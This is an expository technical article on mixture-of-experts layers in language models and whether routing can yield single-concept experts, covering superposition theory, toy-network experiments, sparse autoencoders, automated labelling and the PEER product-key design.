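# Mixture-of-experts architectures designed for monosemantic experts

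## Mixture-of-experts layers and the idea of one concept per expert

A mixture-of-experts layer is a neural network layer made up of many smaller networks, called experts, only a few of which run on any one input. Engineers like this design because it lets a language model store far more weights than it uses for each word. The design is now standard, and Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) note in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that the ten highest-ranked models with published architectures on one public leaderboard all use it.

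Some researchers also hope that splitting a layer into experts will divide it by subject, so that each expert, or some smaller piece of the layer, stands for one concept that a person can name. The parts of an ordinary language model mostly don't correspond to single concepts, and the usual remedy is to train a separate tool to untangle the finished model. An alternative would be to build the model out of nameable parts from the start.

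### How the layer computes

The language models in question are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector of d numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds the update to it. Attention layers carry information between tokens, and feed-forward layers work on each token separately. Experts replace the feed-forward layers.

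A feed-forward layer consists of hidden neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the d numbers in the residual stream and passes it through an activation function. The simplest one, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The resulting number, the neuron's activation, scales a fixed output vector of width d, and the layer's update is the sum of these scaled vectors. Many current models use gated neurons, which pass one weighted sum through an activation function and multiply the result by a second weighted sum, so their activations can also be negative. In a dense model, every neuron runs on every token.

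A mixture-of-experts layer holds N separate feed-forward networks E₁ to E_N, each with m hidden neurons, together with a small learned function, the router, that decides which of them run. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write its output for a residual-stream vector x as

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over all N experts.

The routing weight gᵢ is zero for every expert that the router passes over, so the computer never has to run those experts. To get the weights, the router first computes a score sᵢ for each expert, normally a weighted sum of the entries of x. It keeps the k highest scores and converts them with a softmax:

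gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), where j runs over the selected experts only.

Take a toy layer with N = 4, k = 2, d = 2 and two ReLU neurons per expert, and a token whose vector is x = (1, 2). Suppose the router's scores come out as 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0. Experts 1 and 3 win. Since exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, the routing weights are 7.39 / 10.11 = 0.73 and 2.72 / 10.11 = 0.27. In expert 1, one neuron sums the two entries of x and gets 3, which it writes along the direction (1, 0). The other subtracts the second entry from the first and gets −1, which ReLU turns into zero. Expert 1 therefore outputs (3, 0). Let expert 3 output (1, 4). The layer's update is

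y = 0.73 × (3, 0) + 0.27 × (1, 4) = (2.46, 1.08),

and the residual stream moves on as (3.46, 3.08). Experts 2 and 4 contributed nothing and cost nothing.

The unselected experts still take up memory, so such models have two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number active on each token. Each toy expert has eight weights (two neurons, each with two input and two output weights) and the router has eight more, so the layer stores 40 parameters but uses 24 on this token. The fraction of experts active, k/N, is one half, which is higher than in practice. Herbst and colleagues give 0.25 for Mixtral-8x7B and about 0.06 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model that recurs in this research, is named for its two sizes, roughly one billion active parameters out of seven billion.

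A mixture and a dense model that use the same computation per token can have very different numbers of parameters. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) matched two such models almost exactly on computation per token, but the mixture had 274 million parameters and the dense model had 104 million. If the mixture is easier to interpret, the reason may be its sparse routing or its additional parameters.

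### Features, and two ways for a neuron to be mixed

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". The term is hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and used this one: a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They admitted that this is slightly circular. They also assumed, as most of the field does, that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that activations move further along that direction when the feature is stronger.

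A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Polysemantic neurons are far more common in language models.

An example with two gated neurons shows how this happens. In the simplest case, French text moves their activations along (1, 0) and legal language moves them along (0, 1). Both neurons are then monosemantic, because the first responds only to French and the second only to legal language.

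Rotating the two directions by 45 degrees turns French into (0.71, 0.71) and law into (0.71, −0.71). The directions are still at right angles, so both features can still be recovered exactly. For example, adding the two activations and multiplying by 0.71 gives the strength of the French feature, however much legal language the passage contains. But the first neuron now rises for both features, and the second rises for French and falls for law, so anyone who inspected either neuron alone would call it polysemantic.

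The third arrangement adds chess notation as a third feature. Three directions cannot all be at right angles in two dimensions, so the network does best to spread them 120 degrees apart. This is called superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions and their directions overlap. French text now produces a false reading of −0.5 for each of the other two features, which a ReLU in a later layer can set to zero. If law and chess occur together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, and a ReLU cannot correct that. This error matters little as long as passages rarely combine law and chess. Elhage and colleagues found this trade-off when they trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, it stored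 all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Superposition therefore guarantees that some neurons are polysemantic, because there are fewer neurons than features. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as both neurons are in the rotated arrangement. So a design can achieve low superposition without aligning features with neurons.

An activation function might align features with neurons, because it acts on each neuron separately and so makes the neurons' axes different from other directions. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. It encourages features to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. The residual stream has no privileged basis, since nothing in an ordinary transformer distinguishes its 17th coordinate from any other direction.

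The literature does not always distinguish monosemanticity from the absence of superposition. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) state that a mixed neuron can survive the removal of superposition, and that by "more monosemantic" they mean only that there is less superposition. Their claim is therefore weaker than the phrase suggests on its own.

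### Untangling and labelling a finished model

The established way of finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train on a finished model's activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) helped to establish it for language models. The autoencoder takes an activation vector a, expands it into a much longer list z, and tries to rebuild a from that list. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a common form:

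z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(a − b_pre) + b_enc)), and â = W_dec z + b_dec.

The W's are learned matrices and the b's learned offsets. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. An older variant omits TopK and adds a penalty to the training loss, which becomes ‖â − a‖² + λ‖z‖₁, so every active entry increases the loss. Both variants represent each token with a few entries from a large dictionary. This assumes that each token involves only a few of the many concepts a model has learned. Each entry is called a latent, and its column in W_dec is a direction in the model's activation space. Mankash and colleagues, for example, expanded vectors of 768 numbers into 12,288 latents and kept 38 of them per token.

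If it works, the dictionary reverses superposition by giving features that shared neurons a latent each. However, it requires a further training run for every layer studied, and the reconstruction â never exactly matches the original activation a. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) give this reconstruction error as a reason to build the dictionary into the model itself.

A dictionary of this size, like a list of neurons or experts, is too long for people to label by hand, so language models now do most of the labelling. This method, called automated interpretation, dates from OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 wrote and scored a description of every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) set out the steps for latents in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.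 They ran the model over ten million tokens of text and recorded where each latent was active. One language model, the explainer, was given 40 short passages with the active tokens marked and described what they had in common. A second, the scorer, was given that description and other passages, and tried to predict where the latent was active.

The scorer's task varies by method. In simulation, the scorer predicts the unit's activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. In detection, it judges only whether a whole passage activates the unit. In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether those tokens are the ones that activate the unit.

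The choice of examples matters as much as the task. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer given only the strongest activations tends to write a specific description that fails on the weaker ones, while examples from the whole range can lead to a description too vague to be useful. Vague descriptions can also score well, since "text with punctuation" fits nearly anything. Mankash and colleagues correct for this by scoring each unit's passages a second time against a different unit's description. If the right description scores r and the other scores q, they report (r − q)/(1 − q). For example, a raw score of 0.70 falls to 0.50 when the other description scores 0.40.

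Such scores appear less reliable than their precision suggests. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored latents from several kinds of sparse autoencoder while varying the text corpus, the random draw of passages, the explainer and the wording of the descriptions. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the kind of autoencoder did, on all four metrics they tried. For simulation scores on one small model, the random draw alone accounted for 59 percent of the variance and the autoencoder's design for less than 7 percent. They compared autoencoders with one another, and the gap between an expert and a dense neuron could well be larger. Still, comparing scores from different papers tells us very little, and comparisons within a single pipeline are more informative.

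### The proposal, and the units it could apply to

In a dense layer, every neuron runs on every token, so any two features that share a neuron can interfere whenever they occur together. Routing removes some of this interference. For example, an expert that never receives legal text doesn't have to represent legal concepts. If each expert receives only a few kinds of token, it has few features to represent and perhaps enough neurons to give each its own. In the extreme case, the whole expert serves a single function. Chaudhari and colleagues found less superposition in toy networks with a smaller active fraction.

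The argument has two gaps. First, ordinary training does not require the router to sort tokens by anything a person would recognise. The router learns whatever selection helps predict the next token, usually under a load-balancing loss that pushes it to use all experts about equally. Second, a layer may have too few experts to give each concept its own. The six models that Ye and colleagues studied have between 32 and 128 experts per layer, whereas one of the autoencoders that Paulo and colleagues labelled has 131,000 latents for a single layer of a mid-sized model. If the number of latents is even a rough guide to the number of concepts, each expert would have to cover about a thousand concepts in a layer with 128 experts and about four thousand in a layer with 32. A designer can respond by using far more experts or by looking for single concepts in something smaller than an expert.

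Hence "monosemantic" attaches to different things in different papers.

| Unit | Number per layer | Its activity on one token |
|---|---|---|
| Whole expert | N | size of its weighted output, gᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖ |
| Hidden neuron inside an expert | N × m | the neuron's activation times gᵢ |
| Output coordinate | d | one entry of y |

Park and colleagues claim that whole experts are monosemantic. Herbst and colleagues make the same claim about ordinary models, which were not designed to have monosemantic experts. One of their examples is an expert in OLMoE that promotes the closing brackets of LaTeX, a typesetting language. They measure an expert's activity by the size of its weighted output rather than by its routing weight alone, because the router may select an expert whose output is close to zero.

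In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) interpret individual neurons inside the experts. They treat all the experts' neurons in their design, MoE-X, as one very wide layer in which most activations are zero.

Mankash and colleagues chose the output coordinate as the unit to represent one concept. Each of the 768 experts in their layer computes a single number and writes it to its own residual-stream coordinate, which no other expert in the layer can write to. The coordinates of the layer's update therefore have a special status that they lack in an ordinary transformer. The design still allows the eight hidden neurons within each expert to mix concepts.

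Sometimes two of these units coincide. An expert with a single hidden neuron is both an expert and a neuron, and in the layer of Mankash and colleagues every coordinate corresponds to exactly one expert. Otherwise, evidence for one unit does not carry over to another. An expert with a thousand monosemantic neurons may handle a thousand unrelated concepts, and the neurons of an expert with one clear function may make no sense individually. Herbst and colleagues infer coherent experts from monosemantic neurons, but this also requires the premise that the router sends each expert a coherent family of tokens. Ye and colleagues think a single expert is too small a unit, because individual experts stay polysemantic while the path a token takes through the experts of successive layers carries one meaning.

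## Why sparse routing might reduce superposition

A dense layer computes every neuron, even those whose activations turn out to be zero. Superposition makes more use of these idle neurons by having several rare features share them. If a layer could skip idle neurons, sharing would save less computation, which is the theoretical reason to expect less superposition in a mixture of experts. The evidence comes mostly from toy networks, in which experimenters choose the features and can count how many the network stores.

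### Counting features in a toy network

Elhage and colleagues generated input vectors x with n entries and treated each entry as a feature. Entry i is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into m hidden dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx, and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance that the experimenter sets. Column Wᵢ of the matrix is the direction of feature i in the hidden space. The dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ measures the interference between features i and j, which is how much activity in one falsely registers as the other.

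A stored feature has a direction of length about 1, and a dropped feature has a length of about 0. The sum of the squared lengths, ‖W‖², is thus roughly the number of stored features, and dividing it by m gives the features per dimension. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, this number stayed close to two over a wide range of S, because the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues also defined a measure for single features, the feature dimensionality:

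Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. It gives the share of a dimension that the feature has to itself. Three features spread 120 degrees apart, like French, law and chess in the earlier example, get 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 each. Two opposite features get 1/2 each, and a feature at right angles to all the others gets 1.

The smallest case has two features and one hidden dimension. Elhage and colleagues varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and also how often the features occurred. The network either dropped the second feature, stored both features in the one dimension with opposite signs, or dropped the first feature and stored only the second. It switched abruptly between these outcomes, as a calculation of the loss for each arrangement predicted. Elhage and colleagues called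 these switches phase changes and found them somewhat encouraging, because if superposition stops at a sharp boundary instead of fading gradually, there may be conditions under which a network has none.

### The price of a neuron

A penalty on the hidden activations easily removes superposition from the toy network, but the loss rises because the network drops its less important features. With a fixed number of neurons, superposition lets the network represent more features and reach a lower loss.

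The real constraint on a language model is computation, not the number of neurons. A mixture of experts that runs a fraction k/N of its neurons can have N/k times as many neurons as a dense model for the same computation.

Elhage and colleagues considered the extreme case in which a neuron uses computation only when it is active. Suppose a neuron responds to French on 1 percent of tokens and to chess on 0.1 percent. Replacing it with two dedicated neurons would double the computation in a dense layer, but in the extreme case the total computation stays the same. Sharing a neuron then saves no computation and still causes interference whenever French and chess occur together. Real mixtures lie somewhere between the dense layer and this extreme, and Elhage and colleagues concluded that they should have less superposition than dense layers. They thought the extreme case itself was too optimistic,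 and they did not claim that mixtures were the right approach.

Current models are far from this limit. If the router uses all experts equally, each expert and all its neurons run on a fraction k/N of the tokens. At an active fraction of 0.06, a neuron dedicated to a feature that occurs once in 10,000 tokens runs on 600 of them, compared with all 10,000 in a dense layer. That is about 17 times fewer tokens than in the dense layer, but still 600 times more than in the limiting case. Some features are much rarer. Elhage and colleagues gave the example of people with a modest public presence, whom a model may know about although they come up less than once in a million tokens. The argument gives a reason to expect somewhat less superposition in an ordinary mixture, and a stronger reason to expect it in designs with very many small experts.

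It also assumes that if a network has neurons to spare, each neuron will respond to a single feature. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tested this in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. They used a fixed random projection to compress 512 features, on average eight of them present at a time, into a 64-dimensional input, and trained a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover them. They then presented each feature alone and counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9 percent of its total response. This tests whether features align with individual neurons, as well as whether they overlap.

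Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different neurons. In the best case, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five more had two. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which keep a neuron at zero until its feature is clearly present. When Jermyn and colleagues started training with biases of about −1, nearly every feature got its own neuron at any learning rate. Adding neurons also increased the number of monosemantic ones, even after the loss had levelled off.

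Spare neurons make a monosemantic solution possible, but that solution may not have a lower loss than a polysemantic one. The same network, trained with the same loss, can become monosemantic or polysemantic depending on how training starts. A mixture of experts could supply the spare neurons with little extra computation. Jermyn and colleagues looked for a way to do this but did not find one. They tried removing connections at random to reduce the computation in wide layers, but the loss rose so much that fully connected layers did better for the same computation.

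They also saw a gradual transition rather than a sharp phase change. As they made features more frequent, polysemantic neurons replaced monosemantic ones, and almost no monosemantic neurons were left once a typical input contained twice as many features as it had dimensions. Their measure differs from that of Elhage and colleagues, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a sharp transition looks less likely for neurons than for directions.

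### Splitting the toy network into experts

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested the prediction about mixtures directly. They kept the independent, sparse features and made each expert a toy network that compresses the input and reconstructs it with its own matrix W. A linear router chooses k experts for each input, with no load-balancing loss. They computed feature dimensionality and features per dimension inside each expert. The main comparison used 100 features and the following networks.

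| Network | Experts N | Selected k | Dimensions per expert m | Dimensions in total | Dimensions in use | Active fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | – | – | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 experts | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 10 experts | 10 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 20 experts | 20 | 5 | 1 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 |

The mixtures showed less superposition than the dense network. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson's explanation is that a feature competes for space only with the other features in its own expert. A table of the interference between all features of all experts is block-diagonal, with one block per expert and zeros everywhere else.

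The dense network still reconstructed its inputs better at every level of feature sparsity. Its loss was lower by about 0.03 to 0.08, and the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson describe the losses as comparable and suggest that interpretability may come without a sacrifice in performance, which is a generous reading given how consistent the gap was.

The comparison also doesn't quite match the theory, because Elhage and colleagues reasoned about networks with equal computation, where a mixture has more neurons. Here all four networks have 20 hidden dimensions, and the mixtures use a quarter or a fifth of them on each input. At equal computation, the mixtures would have had 80 or 100 dimensions. Their smaller size helps explain their higher loss, but it also makes their lower superposition harder to interpret. If the total number of dimensions is the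 same and the router uses all experts equally, fewer features per dimension means fewer stored features. Dropping features was already known to reduce superposition, and one would expect it to raise the loss.

The differences among the three mixtures are even harder to interpret. Their active fractions are 0.25, 0.20 and 0.25, so comparing them can't show what happens as routing becomes sparser. The experts also shrink from five dimensions to one. Because a single dimension has only two directions, a one-dimensional expert can hold little more than one pair of opposite features, regardless of the routing.

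The number of selected experts, k, also changes, from 1 to 2 to 5, and k is part of the measure. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson calculate a mixture's features per dimension by weighting each expert's value by a usage term pₑ, adding up the results and dividing by k. Whether the change in k distorts the comparison depends on what pₑ means. Suppose every expert in all three mixtures stores exactly two features per dimension.

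- If pₑ is the fraction of inputs on which expert e runs, the usage terms add up to k. The weighted sum is 2k, and dividing by k gives 2 for every mixture. Nothing falls mechanically.
- If pₑ is the expert's share of all selections, or its average routing weight, the usage terms add up to 1. The weighted sum is 2, and dividing by k gives 2, 1 and 0.4. The measure falls fivefold although the experts are equally crowded.

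The reported usage figures for individual experts come from networks with k = 1, where the two readings agree, so they don't show which reading is correct. The comparison between the dense network and the mixture of four experts is valid on either reading, because k is also 1 there. A decline from four experts to twenty would be informative only on the first reading.

Feature dimensionality doesn't involve k, so it avoids this problem, but it measures only how much features overlap. The toy network's hidden layer has no activation function and therefore no privileged basis, so even a feature with a dimension to itself can be spread over all the hidden coordinates. Jermyn and colleagues tested whether features line up with neurons, but not in a mixture-of-experts model.

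### The missing phase changes

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson repeated the phase-change experiment with experts and found none of the abrupt switches seen without them as they varied the sparsity and importance of features, even with only two experts. This may be because the features no longer have to compete for one dimension. With two features and two one-dimensional experts, the router can send inputs dominated by the first feature to one expert and those dominated by the second to the other, so making the second feature more important doesn't displace the first.

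Noise may have hidden some of the boundaries. In otherwise identical networks, adding experts lowered the average loss but made the loss vary more between neighbouring settings, even though Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson trained ten networks for each setting and kept the best. They attribute this variation to the instability of training with a router. In their example with two features and three one-dimensional experts, networks that differed only in their starting weights ended with losses of 0.08, 0.04 and 0.025. The network with the highest loss sent every input to the same expert, while the one with the lowest used one expert for each feature alone and the third for both together.

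If the phase changes are absent, this is a mixed result for interpretability. Elhage and colleagues hoped to push a network across a sharp boundary into a state without superposition. A mixture-of-experts model may have no such boundary, and superposition may only decrease gradually as the number of experts grows.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson show that a mixture with no superposition can exist. Assume that at most *a* features are present at once and that each expert has at least *a* dimensions. One can then build a separate expert for every possible set of *a* features and have the router pick the expert whose set matches the input. Each expert has enough dimensions to represent all its features at right angles to one another. However, this requires too many experts to be practical, since 100 features taken five at a time would need 75,287,520.

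### Interference inside an expert and between experts

The zeros in the block-diagonal table don't depend on training. If the hidden layers of all N experts are laid side by side as one vector of N × m numbers, a feature in expert 1 can have non-zero entries only in the first m places, and a feature in expert 2 only in the next m. Their dot product is therefore zero whatever the weights are, even if they are random.

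In the toy network, this separation extends to the output because each of the 100 features has its own output coordinate. In a transformer, however, the selected experts all add their outputs to a residual stream of width d, which is usually much smaller than the total number of hidden neurons in the layer, so their output directions have to overlap.

Return to the earlier example, in which the router selected experts 1 and 3 with routing weights 0.73 and 0.27. Let a French feature in expert 1 write along (1, 0) and a legal feature in expert 3 write along (0.6, 0.8), both with strength 1. The update is

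y = 0.73 × (1, 0) + 0.27 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.89, 0.22).

A later layer that reads the strength of French along (1, 0) gets 0.89 instead of the true value, 0.73. The extra 0.16 is the second routing weight times the overlap of the output directions, 0.27 × 0.6. The two experts interfere even though their hidden layers are separate. Selecting only one expert per token avoids this within a layer, but attention and the other layers can still interfere because they write to the same residual stream. Mankash and colleagues use separate output coordinates for the experts, which removes the overlap within a layer.

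Superposition also complicates routing. The toy router receives every feature in a separate coordinate and can sort inputs by any of them. A router in a transformer reads the residual stream, where features already overlap, so a feature can raise the score of an unrelated expert. The networks of Jermyn and colleagues are more realistic in this respect because they have 512 features in 64 input dimensions. The argument supports the claim that features compete with fewer others inside each expert, but it gives no reason to expect the residual stream to become less crowded.

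### Which features end up together

Less competition inside an expert helps a human reader only if the features that remain belong together. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson define specialization by which features the router sends to an expert and how the expert represents them, rather than by the usual measure of how evenly the router uses the experts. When the router picks one expert per input (k = 1), the inputs that go to an expert form a cone, so making an input stronger or weaker never changes its expert. They say that an expert occupies feature i if an input containing only that feature goes to it, and they call the expert specialized if it occupies some features and represents them with relatively little overlap. They acknowledge that the definition may not carry over to k > 1, because the inputs that reach an expert then form a union of several cones.

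Researchers tested whether an expert learns to represent a feature cleanly if the router assigns that feature to it at the start of training. They set the router's starting weights by hand in a network with 20 features, whose importance fell off steeply, and four experts of five dimensions each. When each expert started with one feature, it represented that feature cleanly and no other. When the first expert started with the five most important features, it represented four of them cleanly, but the other experts did not cleanly represent the less important features they started with. When features were assigned at random, each expert represented only the most important of its own. When all features were equally important, they all remained in superposition, though the features an expert started with overlapped less than its others.

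The starting assignment clearly has an effect. But these runs used S = 0.1, which in the notation of Elhage and colleagues means each feature is present in 90 percent of inputs. Dense networks also keep only their most important features when features are this common, so part of the pattern may not be caused by routing.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson also trained larger networks with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions each, 100 networks for each of two kinds of starting weights. With ordinary random weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts represented no feature cleanly and 387 represented exactly one. Assigning features to experts at the start reduced the number with no clean feature to 335, but the average was still only about one clean feature per expert. Clean features were strongly linked to routing. In the randomly started networks, when an expert had one clean feature and that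 feature was the only one present, the router chose that expert 67 percent of the time. In the networks with assigned features, the router chose a clean feature's expert every time that feature appeared alone.

The toy features in these experiments are independent of one another, but real features are related, and this creates a problem. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue that the theory of superposition favours experts with unrelated contents, because features can share neurons with little interference when they rarely occur together. An expert that handles French grammar and French cooking has to keep them separate because they often occur together, but an expert can use the same neurons for French grammar and chess openings, which seldom do. A router that keeps interference low would therefore put French grammar with chess, and the resulting expert would be efficient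 and polysemantic.

This is the opposite of what one might conclude from Elhage and colleagues. Routing makes it easier to give features dedicated neurons, but as long as an expert has more features than it has room for, the most efficient way to fill it is with unrelated features. Lasy and colleagues found some evidence for this in two trained models. They took the 20 sparse autoencoder latents that best predicted the selection of each expert and grouped their descriptions by meaning. An expert devoted to one subject should have all 20 in one group. Experts averaged 11.3 groups in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in a late layer of OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for random assignment. The experts are therefore more coherent than chance, but most of them cover far more than one concept.

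### Theory and small trained models since then

Later theory has added little. *DynaMoE* (2026) restates the capacity argument in words but does not test it. It argues that more experts give a layer more room relative to the number of features active in it, so designers should put extra experts in the layers where features are most crowded. No independent replication of the toy experiments with experts appears to have been published by October 2026.

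The closest thing to a follow-up is an experiment on small language models in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a five-layer mixture-of-experts model and a five-layer dense model on about a billion tokens of scientific text, code and simple stories. The two models had equal active parameters, which is closer to the comparison Elhage and colleagues had in mind. Chaudhari and colleagues then trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs both models' activations from a single set of latents, on the third layer's output. The crosscoder found 18,940 latents shared by both models, 3,226 that belong mainly to the dense model and 910 that belong mainly to the mixture.

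At face value, the mixture represents about 10 percent fewer features than the dense model. That could mean less superposition, but the mixture could also have learned less, or the crosscoder could have captured it less well. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati conclude that the mixture has more specialized features. Yet the latents found only in the mixture were active more often than the shared ones, which is odd for specialized features, and some of the supposedly shared latents pointed in opposite directions in the two models. Chaudhari and colleagues did not examine what the latents respond to. Herbst and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They probed neurons in full-sized models and found that those in experts were less polysemantic than those in dense layers, and that the difference grew as routing became sparser.

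## Retrieving a few single-neuron experts from a pool of a million

The smallest possible expert has one hidden neuron. *Mixture of A Million Experts* (Xu Owen He, 2024) introduced parameter-efficient expert retrieval (PEER), a layer built from more than a million such experts. Its purpose was efficiency, but interpretability researchers later took it up because it has so many experts, each as small as possible.

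The first obstacle is that a standard router scores every expert, using d multiplications for each. With a million experts and d = 2,048, that is about 2.1 billion multiplications per token. Running 128 single-neuron experts takes about half a million, so routing would require roughly 4,000 times as much computation as running the selected experts.

### Product keys

PEER's solution comes from *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2019). The paper describes a memory layer, a large table of learned vectors from which the network looks up a few for each token. A small query network turns x into a query vector q. Each entry has a key, and the entry's score is the dot product of its key with q.

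Lample and colleagues built each key by joining two half-length sub-keys, one from each of two lists. Two lists of √N sub-keys give N different pairs. If q₁ and q₂ are the two halves of the query, the pair made of sub-key cᵢ from the first list and c′ⱼ from the second has the score

s(i, j) = q₁·cᵢ + q₂·c′ⱼ.

The search scores the two short lists separately and keeps the best k of each. It then adds the two scores in each of the k² possible pairs and keeps the k pairs with the highest totals.

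This search never misses a pair that belongs in the true top k. If sub-key i is not among the best k of its list, then k other sub-keys in that list score higher, and pairing each with any sub-key j from the second list gives k pairs that score higher than (i, j). The same argument applies to the second list.

For example, suppose there are 16 experts in a 4 × 4 grid, with k = 2 and the query (1, 2, 2, 1), so that q₁ = (1, 2) and q₂ = (2, 1). Let the row sub-keys be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1), which score 1, 2, 3 and 0. Let the column sub-keys be (2, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, −2), which score 5, 1, −1 and 0. The search keeps rows 3 and 2 and columns 1 and 2, then adds the row and column scores for each of the four pairs, which gives 8 for (3, 1), 7 for (2, 1), 4 for (3, 2) and 3 for (2, 2). It selects experts (3, 1) and (2, 1), which have the two highest scores in the full grid,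 and a softmax gives them routing weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

| | Column 1 (5) | Column 2 (1) | Column 3 (−1) | Column 4 (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (1) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 2 (2) | **7** | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 3 (3) | **8** | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Row 4 (0) | 5 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

PEER arranges 1,048,576 experts in a 1,024 × 1,024 grid. Each of its eight query networks, called heads, selects its own k = 16 experts from the same pool, so at most 128 experts run on a token, an active fraction of about 0.0001. The operations below assume queries of 512 numbers, the length that Lample and colleagues used.

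| | One head | Eight heads |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring every key | 537 million multiplications | 4.3 billion multiplications |
| Product keys | 524,288 multiplications and 256 additions | 4.2 million multiplications and 2,048 additions |

The saving is about a thousandfold, but the grid restricts which experts a head can select together. In any such grid, s(1, 1) + s(2, 2) equals s(1, 2) + s(2, 1), because both sums contain the same four sub-key scores. No query can therefore rank both (1, 1) and (2, 2) above both (1, 2) and (2, 1), even if a token needs the first two. Having several heads reduces this problem, since one head can fetch (1, 1) and another (2, 2).

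### What a single-neuron expert computes

Each expert in PEER has an input vector u and an output vector v, both of width d:

e(x) = σ(uᵀx) v,

where σ is the activation function. The layer adds up the selected experts of all heads:

y = Σ gⱼ σ(uⱼᵀx) vⱼ.

An entry in the memory layer of Lample and colleagues has only the vector v, so its contribution depends on the routing weight alone. A PEER expert contributes only if the router selects it by its key and its neuron then responds to x. With ReLU, a selected expert whose neuron stays at zero adds nothing. *OmniMoE* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly describes PEER's experts as static vectors without this non-linear step, a description that fits the older memory layer.

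If each head selects a single expert, the layer computes the same function as one ordinary expert with eight hidden neurons. PEER in effect assembles a small network for each token from a shared pool of neurons. It could use the same neuron for French in a passage on French law and in one on French cooking, whereas two ordinary experts would each need their own.

The formula also resembles a sparse autoencoder. If aⱼ = gⱼ σ(uⱼᵀx), the layer's output is Σ aⱼvⱼ, a weighted sum of at most 128 vectors from a fixed dictionary of about a million. This dictionary is about eight times as large as that of the 131,000-latent autoencoder that Paulo and colleagues labelled. There is no reconstruction error because the sum is the layer's actual output.

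But a dense layer's output has the same form, only with many more vectors active at once. Sparsity makes each token's list of active vectors short enough to read, but the entries may still lack clear meanings. Spare neurons can still end up polysemantic, as in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues. Also, all 1,024 experts in a row of the product-key grid share half of their key, so they tend to become candidates together whether or not they have anything in common. An expert's own vector u can correct for this by keeping its neuron silent on the wrong tokens, but training may not use it that way.

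None of He's experiments tested what the experts respond to. He's motives were efficiency and lifelong learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data by adding experts and freezing the old ones. Others tested PEER's interpretability, including Yang and colleagues, who scored it on a test with chess-playing models.

### The scaling law behind tiny experts

The case for tiny experts rests on Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, who ran over 100 training experiments to find out how the size of experts affects the loss. They define granularity, G, as the width of a standard feed-forward layer divided by the width of one expert. At G = 4, each expert is a quarter of the standard width and the router selects four times as many, so the number of active parameters stays the same. For a mixture with P total parameters and D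 training tokens, their fitted loss is

L = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1 / G^0.58) / P^0.115 + 30.8 / D^0.147.

The loss falls as the total number of parameters (P) and the number of active experts (G) rise, while the compute and memory needed to run the model depend mainly on its active parameters. "Mixture of A Million Experts" concludes that a layer should have as many experts as possible, each as small as possible.

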